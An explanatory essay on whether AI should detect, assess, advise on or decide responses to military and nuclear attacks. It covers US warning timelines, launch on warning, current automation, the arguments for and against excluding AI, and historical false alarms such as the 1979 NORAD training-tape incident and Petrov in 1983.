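# Should AI warn of attacks, advise on the response or decide it? Hacking, error and military command

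## How is an attack detected and answered, and where is AI used today?

Early warning means detecting and reporting an attack that is under way or about to begin, in time for someone to act on it. Commanders then respond through command and control, which is the people, procedures and equipment they use to receive information, make decisions and send orders. For nuclear weapons, the whole system is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It carries warnings to a country's leaders and their orders to its nuclear forces.

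Artificial intelligence could be used at almost any step between detecting an attack and responding to it. Some people argue that it should have no part in either warning or response, partly because enemies can hack AI systems, so a military could not rely on them to report an attack. Judging that argument requires knowing what the steps are, who or what carries out each one now, and how much time they have. Nuclear attack is the hardest case, because the time is shortest and nobody can undo a mistake. Most of the public record concerns the United States.

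*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the American nuclear command system back to a line of fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle, which the United States and Canada finished in 1957 to spot Soviet bombers. One of the first computer networks linked the centres that would direct fighters and anti-aircraft missiles against them. By then the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile that could arrive in under thirty minutes, and the Arctic line could not detect it. Larger radars followed, and satellites in the 1970s. The result is a patchwork of separate systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250, and puts the cost of maintaining and modernising them at $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Together they must ensure that a presidential order always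 gets through and that no weapon ever goes off without one, two demands that conflict.

### From launch to response

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out minute by minute what would happen if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. The times in the table come from his reconstruction in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), not from an official timetable.

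| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff reach the President and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
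| 10–17 | The President hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–20 | The President gives an order and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon war room sends the order out |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, unlock their missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

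The first sign of a long-range missile attack is heat from the engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The current American satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, can detect the exhaust plume from orbit within about a minute. When the engines stop, the plume disappears and radar takes over the tracking by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. The main warning radars are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. They can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, so they pick it up much later than the satellites do.

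The warning centres stand between the sensors and the President. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, obtained the rules that Strategic Command wrote for them in 2011, which newer ones may have replaced. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) explains that the rules split the work into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a launch or a nuclear explosion from aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means separating the events that threaten American interests from those that do not. Notification means telling the command centres who, what, when and where. Operators can reduce mistakes by accepting lower sensitivity, but the drafters accepted that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes cites a figure of six to twenty missiles in a quiet shift at the satellites'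 control base in Colorado, and in recent wars the combatants have fired hundreds in a day.

This produces the attack assessment, a judgement of whether a warning is real, who is attacking, with what and against what. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, makes the assessment for North America. Strategic Command takes over if the responsible command cannot make it.

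The warning then moves up through a series of conference calls that *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes as scripted and escalating. The first is for assessing the warning data, the second for coordinating the response once the signs of a launch are stronger, and the last for overseeing the sending of orders. Blair adds that some of the senior advisers fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the President asks them something. The President alone decides. The resulting order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the chosen option, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Bombers can be recalled, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile after it has left the silo.

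By Blair's figures, the President would have about seven minutes to decide, and the radars would report during the first five. Hays estimates fifteen to thirty minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, but only minutes for missiles from submarines, regional missiles and some hypersonic weapons, which would leave the President less time to decide. Blair also assumes that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines near the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. That would be a missed attack, the opposite error to a false alarm, in which the system reports an attack that is not happening.

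### Why two kinds of sensor

The American warning system is supposed to confirm an attack only after it has evidence from "two independent information sources using different physical principles", in the Congressional Research Service's definition. These are usually infrared satellites and ground radar. The rule is officially called dual phenomenology.

Sunlight glinting off something can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo, while space debris returns an echo but gives off no plume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that something fools the satellites on one watch in a thousand and something else fools the radars equally often. If the causes are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same watch only once in a million. This calculation fails when one fault can affect both data streams, for instance in a computer that handles them together. In 1979, a training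 tape at NORAD caused a false alarm this way, downstream of the sensors.

Accounts differ on when the two-sensor rule applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's sequence, staff are calling the President by minute four, well before radar can detect anything, and Hays thinks infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the President. Most likely, one sensor is enough to start the telephone calls, but the confirmed assessment waits for the second. If so, the rule is much better at preventing a mistaken launch than at preventing a false alarm that makes the President start considering one.

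Confirming a satellite warning also requires a second sensor that covers the direction the attack comes from. Hays notes that the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and that in 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from the south. There might be no radar to confirm a satellite warning of an attack on that route.

### Launch on warning

Blair's timetable is rushed because of one option, launch on warning, which means firing in response to a warning before any enemy weapon has landed. Land-based missiles sit in silos whose locations the enemy knows. If the President waits for the explosions, many of those missiles may be destroyed, so to save them the launch order must come while the only evidence of an attack is on screens. A 1968 history by the Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, already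 favoured launch on warning as the best response to a strike from Soviet submarines. The National Security Archive (2019) published an excerpt from that history and also released a 1975 RAND report, which calculated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision.

Sources define "launch under attack" differently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses it for firing after Russian missiles have taken off and before they hit. Hays uses it for firing after the first explosions, and lists a third possibility, riding out the whole attack before replying. He thinks the United States deliberately leaves unclear which of these its plans mainly rely on, because an enemy who cannot tell has less reason to risk a surprise attack. Submarines make waiting possible because an enemy cannot easily find them, and Blair says they would fire only after the first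 Russian warheads land. A President may therefore choose to launch on warning, before the warheads land, but does not have to. The pressure to do so is strongest for the land-based missiles.

Congress has worried about that pressure, and in its defence act for fiscal year 2019 it ordered a study of ways to give the President more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, starts from the fear that the United States might launch on a false warning. AI could reduce the danger or add to it. Hays suggests that clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences with more people, but he also reports a concern that automated aids at this stage could make a miscalculation more likely.

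### Missile defence and cyberattack

A short-range missile aimed at a base or a city may land within minutes, and the usual responses are to take shelter and fire an interceptor. The 2011 rules that Hayes studied therefore put speed ahead of certainty in regional missile warning and allow more false reports in exchange. In peacetime, operators must take two separate actions to release a warning message, which helps prevent accidental warnings. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one. A false alarm at this level may send people to shelters for some hours or waste a scarce interceptor, but if a defence system misidentifies a friendly aircraft as an enemy one, it can kill the crew. The same satellites feed both the regional and the strategic warning systems, so a fault in the shared equipment can affect both.

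A cyberattack has no visible plume as a missile launch does, so defenders look for it in the records of their own networks. They may find it weeks after it began, and can take much longer to work out who did it. The first response, such as cutting off a computer or blocking a connection, usually takes little effort and is easy to reverse, and security software has long done this automatically. Striking back at the attacker is a separate decision that rarely has to be made within ten minutes. Hays describes work at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on autonomous programs to defend important military networks under attack. A cyberattack also becomes a nuclear concern when the intruder is inside the nuclear warning system. Hays opens his imagined nuclear crisis with months of cyberattacks, some of them mapping the weak points of NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications). Leaders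 in that position would have to treat an intrusion as a possible prelude to missiles.

### Five tasks and three kinds of program

Arguments about AI in nuclear command often treat five very different jobs as one. Detecting means noticing that something has happened, such as a launch. Assessing means judging what it is and whether it is an attack. Together, these two make up warning. Advising means giving a person options or recommending one. Deciding means choosing the response, and executing means carrying it out, from writing the order to firing the weapon. A machine could do the first of these jobs without doing any of the others.

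"AI" also covers programs that work in different ways. In a rule-based program, people write the rules in advance, such as raising an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set level and moves in a certain way. People can inspect the program line by line, but it does badly in situations its writers did not foresee. A trained classifier gets its rules from examples. Engineers give it many recordings labelled "missile" or "not a missile", and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It then gives each new recording a score for each label. It can pick up patterns that nobody could have written down, but its designers may be unable to explain a particular score. A score of 0.9 for "missile" means a ninety per cent chance only if someone has confirmed such scores against what really happened.

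A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on an enormous amount of writing, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. It can read reports, summarise a crisis and propose courses of action in fluent prose. It is the most flexible of the three and the hardest to test completely, because users can ask it an unlimited range of questions.

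### What machines do in warning now

Automated detection has been in service for decades. Hays points out that early missile-warning radars relied on automatic processing to find possible missiles in cluttered returns, and that satellites in the 1970s automatically recognised the infrared signature of a missile plume. Saltini and colleagues describe a similar arrangement today, in which the system generates an alert if the processed data cross a preset threshold, such as a large enough heat signature or a ballistic path. Other algorithms characterise the threat through sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture or one alert. By their account, most of this processing is rule-based.

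Trained models for filtering out false tracks have reached the testing stage. Tracking software joins successive detections into a path, and a false track results when those detections did not come from a missile. A classifier trained on many true and false tracks can score each new one before it reaches an operator. Hays reports that the US military is exploring AI to tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for picking out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. He gives no error rates for either effort. Evaluating them would require both the rate of false tracks and the rate of real missiles rejected, because software can reduce the first by increasing the second.

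One obstacle to using such tools in the nuclear system is certification, the formal process of showing that a component will behave exactly as intended even under attack. The current infrared satellites have been certified, but Hays observes that the military is fielding large numbers of newer, cheaper satellites that have not, and that nobody has settled how to certify a trained model that merges their data. A warning officer may soon receive more information than before, with less assurance that each piece is reliable.

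### The Synthesis Engine

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" by 24 September (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). According to the unit, existing tools struggle to tell apart objects that fly close together, track new threats and keep their threat models up to date.

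The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geographical data and classified intelligence reports, and look for connections among them that human analysts would miss. It would issue alerts, each with a confidence score. The unit wants results displayed within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The system should handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. Bidders should show that it detects and characterises events, and identifies who caused them, significantly faster and more accurately than existing systems.

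The alerts are meant to support three ways of working. The first has an analyst in the loop, which probably means that nothing goes further until a person has approved it. The second has a human on the loop, so the process runs by itself and a person can step in to stop it. The third is described only as "automated", and for this the unit asks for fast machine-to-machine connections that can drive automated command-and-control processes, in addition to the displays for human operators.

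Of the five tasks, this machine does the detecting and assessing, but in the third mode its output can trigger further steps without human intervention. Peck does not specify those steps, and pointing a radar at a patch of sky is very different from launching an interceptor. The examples in Peck's report come from air and missile defence, with no mention of nuclear command. Saving a few seconds would help most in air and missile defence, where operators short of interceptors have to decide quickly what to shoot at. In Blair's nuclear timetable, the warning teams have about three minutes between the first plume and their first report, and reaching people by telephone takes several of the minutes after that. A nuclear warning centre could benefit more from better grounds for its confidence than from saving a few seconds, and the solicitation calls for accuracy as well as speed.

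If the confidence score combines infrared, radar and intelligence reports into one number, an officer cannot tell from it whether two independent sensors agree or only one gave a very strong reading. Officers could still apply the two-sensor rule only if the display showed each source separately. All this was a request for proposals when Peck wrote, so it shows what the Pentagon wants to buy, which may differ from what it gets.

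Peck mentions that Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026 to put AI into air and missile defence, and that BAE and Scale AI have also teamed up.

### Advising, deciding, executing

Decision support, meaning software that summarises a situation or proposes options for a person to decide on, is also already in use. Saltini and colleagues list programs at Strategic Command and NORAD that lay out options and their consequences for leaders who have little time, and others that calculate where and when each incoming weapon will land. These programs do calculations and retrieve prepared plans, but Strategic Command wants tools that do more. Its head, Admiral Richard Correll, told a defence intelligence conference in Florida that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, and could supply decision-support and wargaming tools that model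 missions quickly. According to GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander*, he also said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, and that the country was "not where we need to be yet" in bringing new technology into use.

His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. There is no public evidence of a machine choosing a nuclear response in the United States, and official policy reserves the choice for the President. Carrying out a launch decision is more automated than making it. Saltini and colleagues describe software that composes the authenticated launch message once a human has decided, though crews must still verify the message and act together.

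Sources disagree about how much of this counts as AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* says nearly the opposite, that AI has long been part of NC3 and is now unavoidable in many of the systems that feed it, for identifying threats, recognising patterns and tracking. Much of the disagreement is over definitions, because the institute includes older automation and the systems around the edge of NC3, while Shanahan means newer models at the core. Even so, his claim looks too strong, since six months earlier Cotton had told the Senate, in a passage that Hays quotes, of opportunities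 to move toward "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture".

Shanahan's larger point is more convincing. He expects AI to influence nuclear decisions indirectly, as intelligence tools and language models outside the nuclear system shape what leaders believe, perhaps without their knowing it. The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, now has nearly two million users, according to GovCIO. When an analyst uses a language model to summarise the day's reports, its output feeds into the assessment even though no one has approved it for nuclear use.

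Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has already begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic both work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak support, because the companies describe that work as research, nuclear security and the study of what their models might contribute to nuclear risks, none of which is missile warning.

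### Russia and China

Much less is public about the other large nuclear powers. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia, like the United States, runs a sprawling Cold War system that links hundreds of sensors, command posts and relays under a single decision-maker. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending a retaliatory order if the leadership were dead. Neither fact shows that Russia now uses trained models in its attack warning.

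China's system is simpler and newer. Saltini and colleagues argue that this lets it adopt modern technology quickly, because it has less old hardware to work around. That is a reason to expect AI in Chinese warning systems, but not evidence that it is there. There is better evidence that China's posture is changing. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), an American official described a Chinese shift toward launch on warning, or "early-warning counterstrike", and said that China had probably loaded more than a hundred silos with solid-fuelled missiles. A country that plans to ride out an attack can tolerate a slow or doubtful warning. If China means to fire before the first warhead lands, it will need fast and accurate warning, and it will face the same pressure to automate that the United States has faced since the 1950s.

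## What is the case for keeping AI out of warning and response?

The argument for keeping AI out of both warning and response requires five premises, though few of its supporters state all five.

1. A wrong response to an attack can be irreversible.
2. AI makes errors that are hard to foresee.
3. Enemies can hack AI.
4. People under time pressure will not reliably catch an AI system's error before they act on it.
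5. Existing methods are good enough without AI.

A nuclear response is irreversible, and so are some lesser responses. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) gives the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were in the loop. These errors killed the crews but did not put whole countries at risk.

The worry about unforeseen errors comes largely from a shortage of real examples to learn from. Dumbacher (2025) points out in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that there have been no nuclear attacks since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An AI detection system would therefore have to learn from missile tests, space tracking and artificially generated data. Messmer adds that a nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries in it, so a model trained on other crises could misread it.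 This shortage matters more for assessing an attack than for detecting a launch. Satellites record real launches every day, and a given missile's plume looks much the same in a test as in a war, but nobody has recordings of a large nuclear salvo or the weeks leading up to one.

AI also has no test that would detect a harmful outcome before it happens, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They contrast this with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

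In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) lists the risks of data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and of the extra openings AI would give to a cyberattack in a crisis. On human checking, Dumbacher cites research in which people with an average familiarity with AI tended to defer to a machine's output, which is known as automation bias.

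Supporters of exclusion say least about whether existing methods are good enough. Dumbacher comes closest to addressing this, arguing that accuracy should come before speed because the United States could still retaliate after an attack. A stronger argument compares AI with other ways to give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a workshop of thirty specialists noted several ways for governments to do this, which may carry more or less risk than AI. Leaders could gain hours if their government stopped planning to launch on warning, whereas faster software would save them minutes at most.

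### What the premises rule out

If a machine chose the response itself, nobody would be in a position to stop its error from causing a launch. The case against letting it decide then needs only two premises, that the outcome is irreversible and that the machine may err or be hacked. It does not depend on how well people check machines. Little would be lost by excluding machines from the decision, because a President can already make it.

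Bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, so the case against AI advisers depends on people failing to catch the mistake. Human advisers also give bad advice, so anyone who wants to exclude AI has to show that its bad advice is harder to catch or more common.

A false warning does harm only if someone acts on it, and a second, independent sensor may contradict it first. Machines already do much of the detecting, so the choice is between older and newer software. Errors, hacking and inattentive operators are reasons to exclude the newer software only if they make the whole system worse than it is now, or worse than it could be with other improvements. The case for keeping AI out of warning depends almost entirely on the premise that they do, and supporters defend that premise less than any other.

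### Who wants to exclude what

Dumbacher, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for the fullest exclusion. She would make both nuclear early warning and command and control "off-limits for AI" because she thinks the risks of hallucination (a model presenting false output as fact) and spoofing (deceiving a system with fake inputs) outweigh the benefits. She insists on human control of warning only until engineers can prevent these faults. She accepts that confirming a launch from satellite or radar data can stay "partially automated", so in effect she is defending the present mix of people and older automation against newer models. She would also allow AI in cybersecurity, business processes and simple jobs such as making sure that backup power comes on.

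International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) wants a "permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons systems. Its *Nuclear Weapons and AI* calls on all nine nuclear-armed states not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. It does not mention early warning separately, and its reasons mostly concern machines that decide whether to launch. In IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), however, the group's chair, Ruth Mitchell, says that integration is well under way and irreversible, and concludes that governments must eliminate the weapons. She may be too pessimistic about the timing, since *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

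IPPNW helped organise a meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican in July 2026, but the meeting's declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), is narrower than IPPNW's own position. It says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. That wording leaves room for careful integration, so citing the laureates as opponents of AI in early warning overstates their position.

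A larger group would let AI warn and advise but never decide. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, thinks AI could give leaders relevant information sooner, leaving them more time to judge it. His conditions are that leaders can check the AI against independent sources and that the warning system still works when the AI fails. He also suggests running several algorithms trained on different data, so that one bad dataset does not cause errors in all of them. The US National Security Commission on AI, quoted by Tamburrini (2023) in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, had earlier reached a similar view, recommending AI for early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors.

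Chris McGuire, who worked with that commission and later at the White House, more bluntly calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, because AI would greatly help detection. He says the restriction should apply to the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, because nobody has used them since 1945 and nobody can know what would follow. Once nuclear weapons are flying, he expects AI to make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use.

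People who agree on whether AI should decide the response still disagree on whether it should advise. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, would accept AI-assisted warning if it had no physical connection to launch authority, but he would not let AI select nuclear targets. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop similarly rated early warning with older, rule-based AI as low-stakes and decision support as higher-risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) considers AI decision support relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, though it wants more research first. They may disagree partly because they have different programs in mind, since one that retrieves a prepared plan is much safer than one that predicts how an enemy will react.

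A few writers would allow a machine to respond. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther argued in 2019 that the time between detecting an attack and the last moment for ordering retaliation had shrunk dangerously. They proposed an American "dead hand", an AI that could make the launch decision if a President could not do so in time. In a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp explained that the Soviet Perimeter system had a different rationale, which was that leaders can wait if they know retaliation is guaranteed. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that any government is unlikely to hand over the launch decision, and that the greater concern is that AI will make people more likely to choose war.

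| Who | May AI warn? | May AI advise? | May AI decide on nuclear use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbacher | No, beyond partial automation | No | No |
| IPPNW | Not mentioned separately | No | No |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Yes, unless "reckless" | Yes, unless "reckless" | No |
| Kimball | Yes, if cut off from launch authority | Not on nuclear targets | No |
| Higgins | Yes, with independent checks | Yes | No |
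| McGuire, on ChinaTalk | Yes | Yes | Not on first use |
| McGiffin and Lowther | Implied | Not the issue | Yes, as a backstop |

### Responsibility and accountability

Some opponents would keep machines out of the decision even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop said that an AI agent cannot feel the consequences of a nuclear attack. This objection rests on an argument about responsibility. We normally hold people responsible for a killing only if they understood what was at stake, could have acted otherwise, and can give reasons for the act and accept blame. Engineers can switch off or retrain a faulty model, but that is a repair, and it is hard to see what punishing the model would mean.

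Blame would then have to fall on the designers, the officers who approved the system and the leader who turned it on. Each might truthfully say they could not have foreseen this particular error. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The usual reply is that a leader who hands a decision to AI is responsible for doing so, much as a commander who lays a minefield is responsible for whoever steps on it. A law could settle in advance that the leader is to blame, but the leader would be answering for a policy adopted in peacetime. Nobody would have judged whether the evidence of an attack justified killing the people targeted. If mass killing is permissible only when a person has made that judgement, a law assigning liability does not make it permissible.

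Accountability also has a practical use, because people tend to take more care over acts they expect to answer for. There may be no court or electorate left after a full nuclear exchange, so accountability works only if leaders think about it beforehand. Legal checks are already slight because, as Dumbacher notes, the American President has sole authority to order even a first strike.

The accountability argument applies mainly to letting AI decide the response. It also applies to AI advice that nobody can explain, because a President who follows it cannot give the reasons for the order. It is a weak argument against machine warning. Nobody has ever held a radar responsible for its reports, and at that stage accountability requires an officer who can explain why confidence in the warning is high.

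### Human judgement and reluctance to kill

The standard example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. According to Messmer, he doubted that the United States would attack with only five, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He treated the alarm as false and did not report an attack, and he was right, because the system had detected sunlight rather than missiles.

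Petrov used knowledge that was not in the sensor data. Parke (2023), who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, asks whether Petrov would have made the same decision, or even had the chance to, if AI had been involved. A model with only the satellite data could not have reasoned as he did, and an officer who trusted a sophisticated model might not have tried to. This is a good reason to keep a sceptical person between the warning system and the leadership.

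The Petrov incident is a much weaker reason to keep AI out of the warning system. The false alarm came from 1983 technology, without any modern machine learning, so it counts against the claim that existing methods are good enough. Petrov's caution would also have delayed the warning if the attack had been real. IPPNW credits several escapes to people who disregarded protocol, but it also says that the world has survived through luck. If the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty, human judgement was a real but unreliable safeguard.

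Reluctance to kill is distinct from judgement. A person may refuse to launch simply because the act is monstrous, even when every indicator points to a real attack. A machine will follow its instructions unless someone has built hesitation into it. Human reluctance makes a mistaken launch less likely but also makes retaliation against a real attack less certain. People who think that retaliation saves nobody once deterrence has failed will welcome this reluctance, while strategists who think that deterrence requires certain retaliation will see it as a defect that an automatic system would remove.

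### Human error and the cost of refusing better warning

People also launch attacks out of fear, anger and misunderstanding. Even Kimball, who argues against AI, says the world is already exposed to "potentially irrational behavior" by the few people who can order a nuclear strike. Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, finds little comfort in leaving the choice to a stressed President with five minutes to decide. He suspects AI could do the most good earlier, in peacetime or during a period of heightened alert.

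This reply means that supporters of excluding AI cannot take human reliability for granted, but it does not justify giving the decision to a machine. Human failings show that people are dangerous deciders, not that a model would be safer. People also differ from each other, so a calm adviser may restrain a frightened leader, while copies of one model are likely to repeat the same mistake.

Rejecting a more accurate warning system can also kill people. A leader might launch because of a false alarm that better software would have filtered out, or people might not reach shelter in time from a short-range missile that it would have detected sooner. Governments are responsible for these deaths too, which are harder to see because no machine caused them. The strength of this argument depends on whether the new system is more accurate, and secrecy makes that difficult for outsiders to check.

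The broader argument for AI is that leaders decide better when they know more. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official who appeared with McGuire on ChinaTalk, suggests that earlier detection could help a President choose between retaliating at once, riding out the attack and doing something else. In a nuclear war, AI could also track which targets had been destroyed. He imagines that fast intelligence could let a conventional weapon replace a nuclear one against some targets, such as a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. That might eventually allow smaller arsenals.

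But better information can also raise tensions. Software that shows more clearly whether missiles are on their way reduces the risk of a mistaken launch, but software that finds the other side's hidden launchers makes a first strike more tempting. Vaddi's forest launcher is an example of the second, more dangerous use. Kimball warns that a country which fears losing its ability to retaliate may strike first or build more weapons. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions, leaving leaders with less time than before. Higgins therefore wants governments to use AI to lengthen deliberation.

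Banning AI from the warning system would not stop AI-made material from reaching leaders either. Dumbacher's own main example is a deepfake, an AI-made video or recording, that reaches a President's phone and makes a missile test look like the start of a war. Her remedies include tracking where information came from and training officials to doubt what they cannot verify.

### A limit on risk instead of a ban

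Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would judge the whole command system by its risk of an accidental launch, whatever mix of people and machines it uses. They suggest a limit such as one accidental launch in ten million years of operation. In their view, banning certain kinds of AI or requiring a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because neither rule guarantees a low risk.

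They borrow the method from the regulation of civil nuclear reactors. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as an AI system reporting a threat that does not exist, and multiply its yearly frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails:

*accidental launches per year = false threats per year × chance that backup systems miss the error × chance that operators miss it × chance that leaders launch*

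Each chance assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI reports one false threat every ten years, backup systems miss one in a thousand of these, operators miss one in a hundred of those that remain, and leaders launch on one in a hundred of those that reach them. The result is one accidental launch in a hundred million years, well within the limit of one in ten million. If operators trust the machine and miss half of the errors, the figure rises to one in two million years, five times the limit. A full estimate would add up the risks from every kind of event that could start this sequence, including hacking.

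Real numbers for this calculation are hard to find. Eighty years of experience cannot confirm a rate of one in ten million, and an enemy who hacks one safeguard may well attack the others. Saltini and Pan accept that a confident estimate may be impossible, or that the lowest achievable risk may still be too high. Their limit also counts only accidental launches. A country could meet it with a warning system that almost never reported anything, so the country would need a separate limit on missed attacks.

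## How often have warnings been false, and how much should one alarm be believed?

Saltini and Pan's calculation starts from the number of false threats a year, and that number is public for one country and one period. After failures at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 worried Congress, investigators counted how often warning officers had to consider a possible attack.

Whenever the sensors report something unusual, duty officers at the main command posts hold a conference call about it. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counted these calls for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine calls, about four a day, on events that were not a threat or on changes to the sensors that might cause odd readings. They held another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980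 they held 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats, or one possible threat every two or three days. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses yearly totals of possible threats for 1977 to 1983, which range from 43 to 255 and add up to 999.

Nearly all of these alarms ended with the first call. In the eighteen months to June 1980, only four led to the second stage, a threat assessment conference. As of 2013, Barrett and colleagues knew of no case in which the United States had reached the last stage, a missile attack conference with the President.

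Real objects triggered two of the four threat conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) says the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The GAO, Congress's audit office, accepted in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that such alarms could happen again, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

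The public counts stop in the mid-1980s, but the alarms continued. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985) told Congress that reports of false events "have not stopped". Global Zero's *Nuclear False Alarms* describes how a Russian exercise set off a missile alarm in December 2020 at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany.

### Test data and a faulty chip

The other two threat conferences began in NORAD's computers. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon showed a mass attack, which National Security Archive documents put at 1,400 missiles. According to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation crossed into the live display. Nobody managed to reproduce exactly how. The usual story is instead that somebody loaded a training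 tape into the wrong computer.

The test's designers had made it look like a real attack, so operators could not tell at once that it was false. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight to decide that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Meanwhile, missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Ten fighters took off, as did the President's flying command post, though the President was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that leaders ruled out retaliation after six minutes, when the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles.

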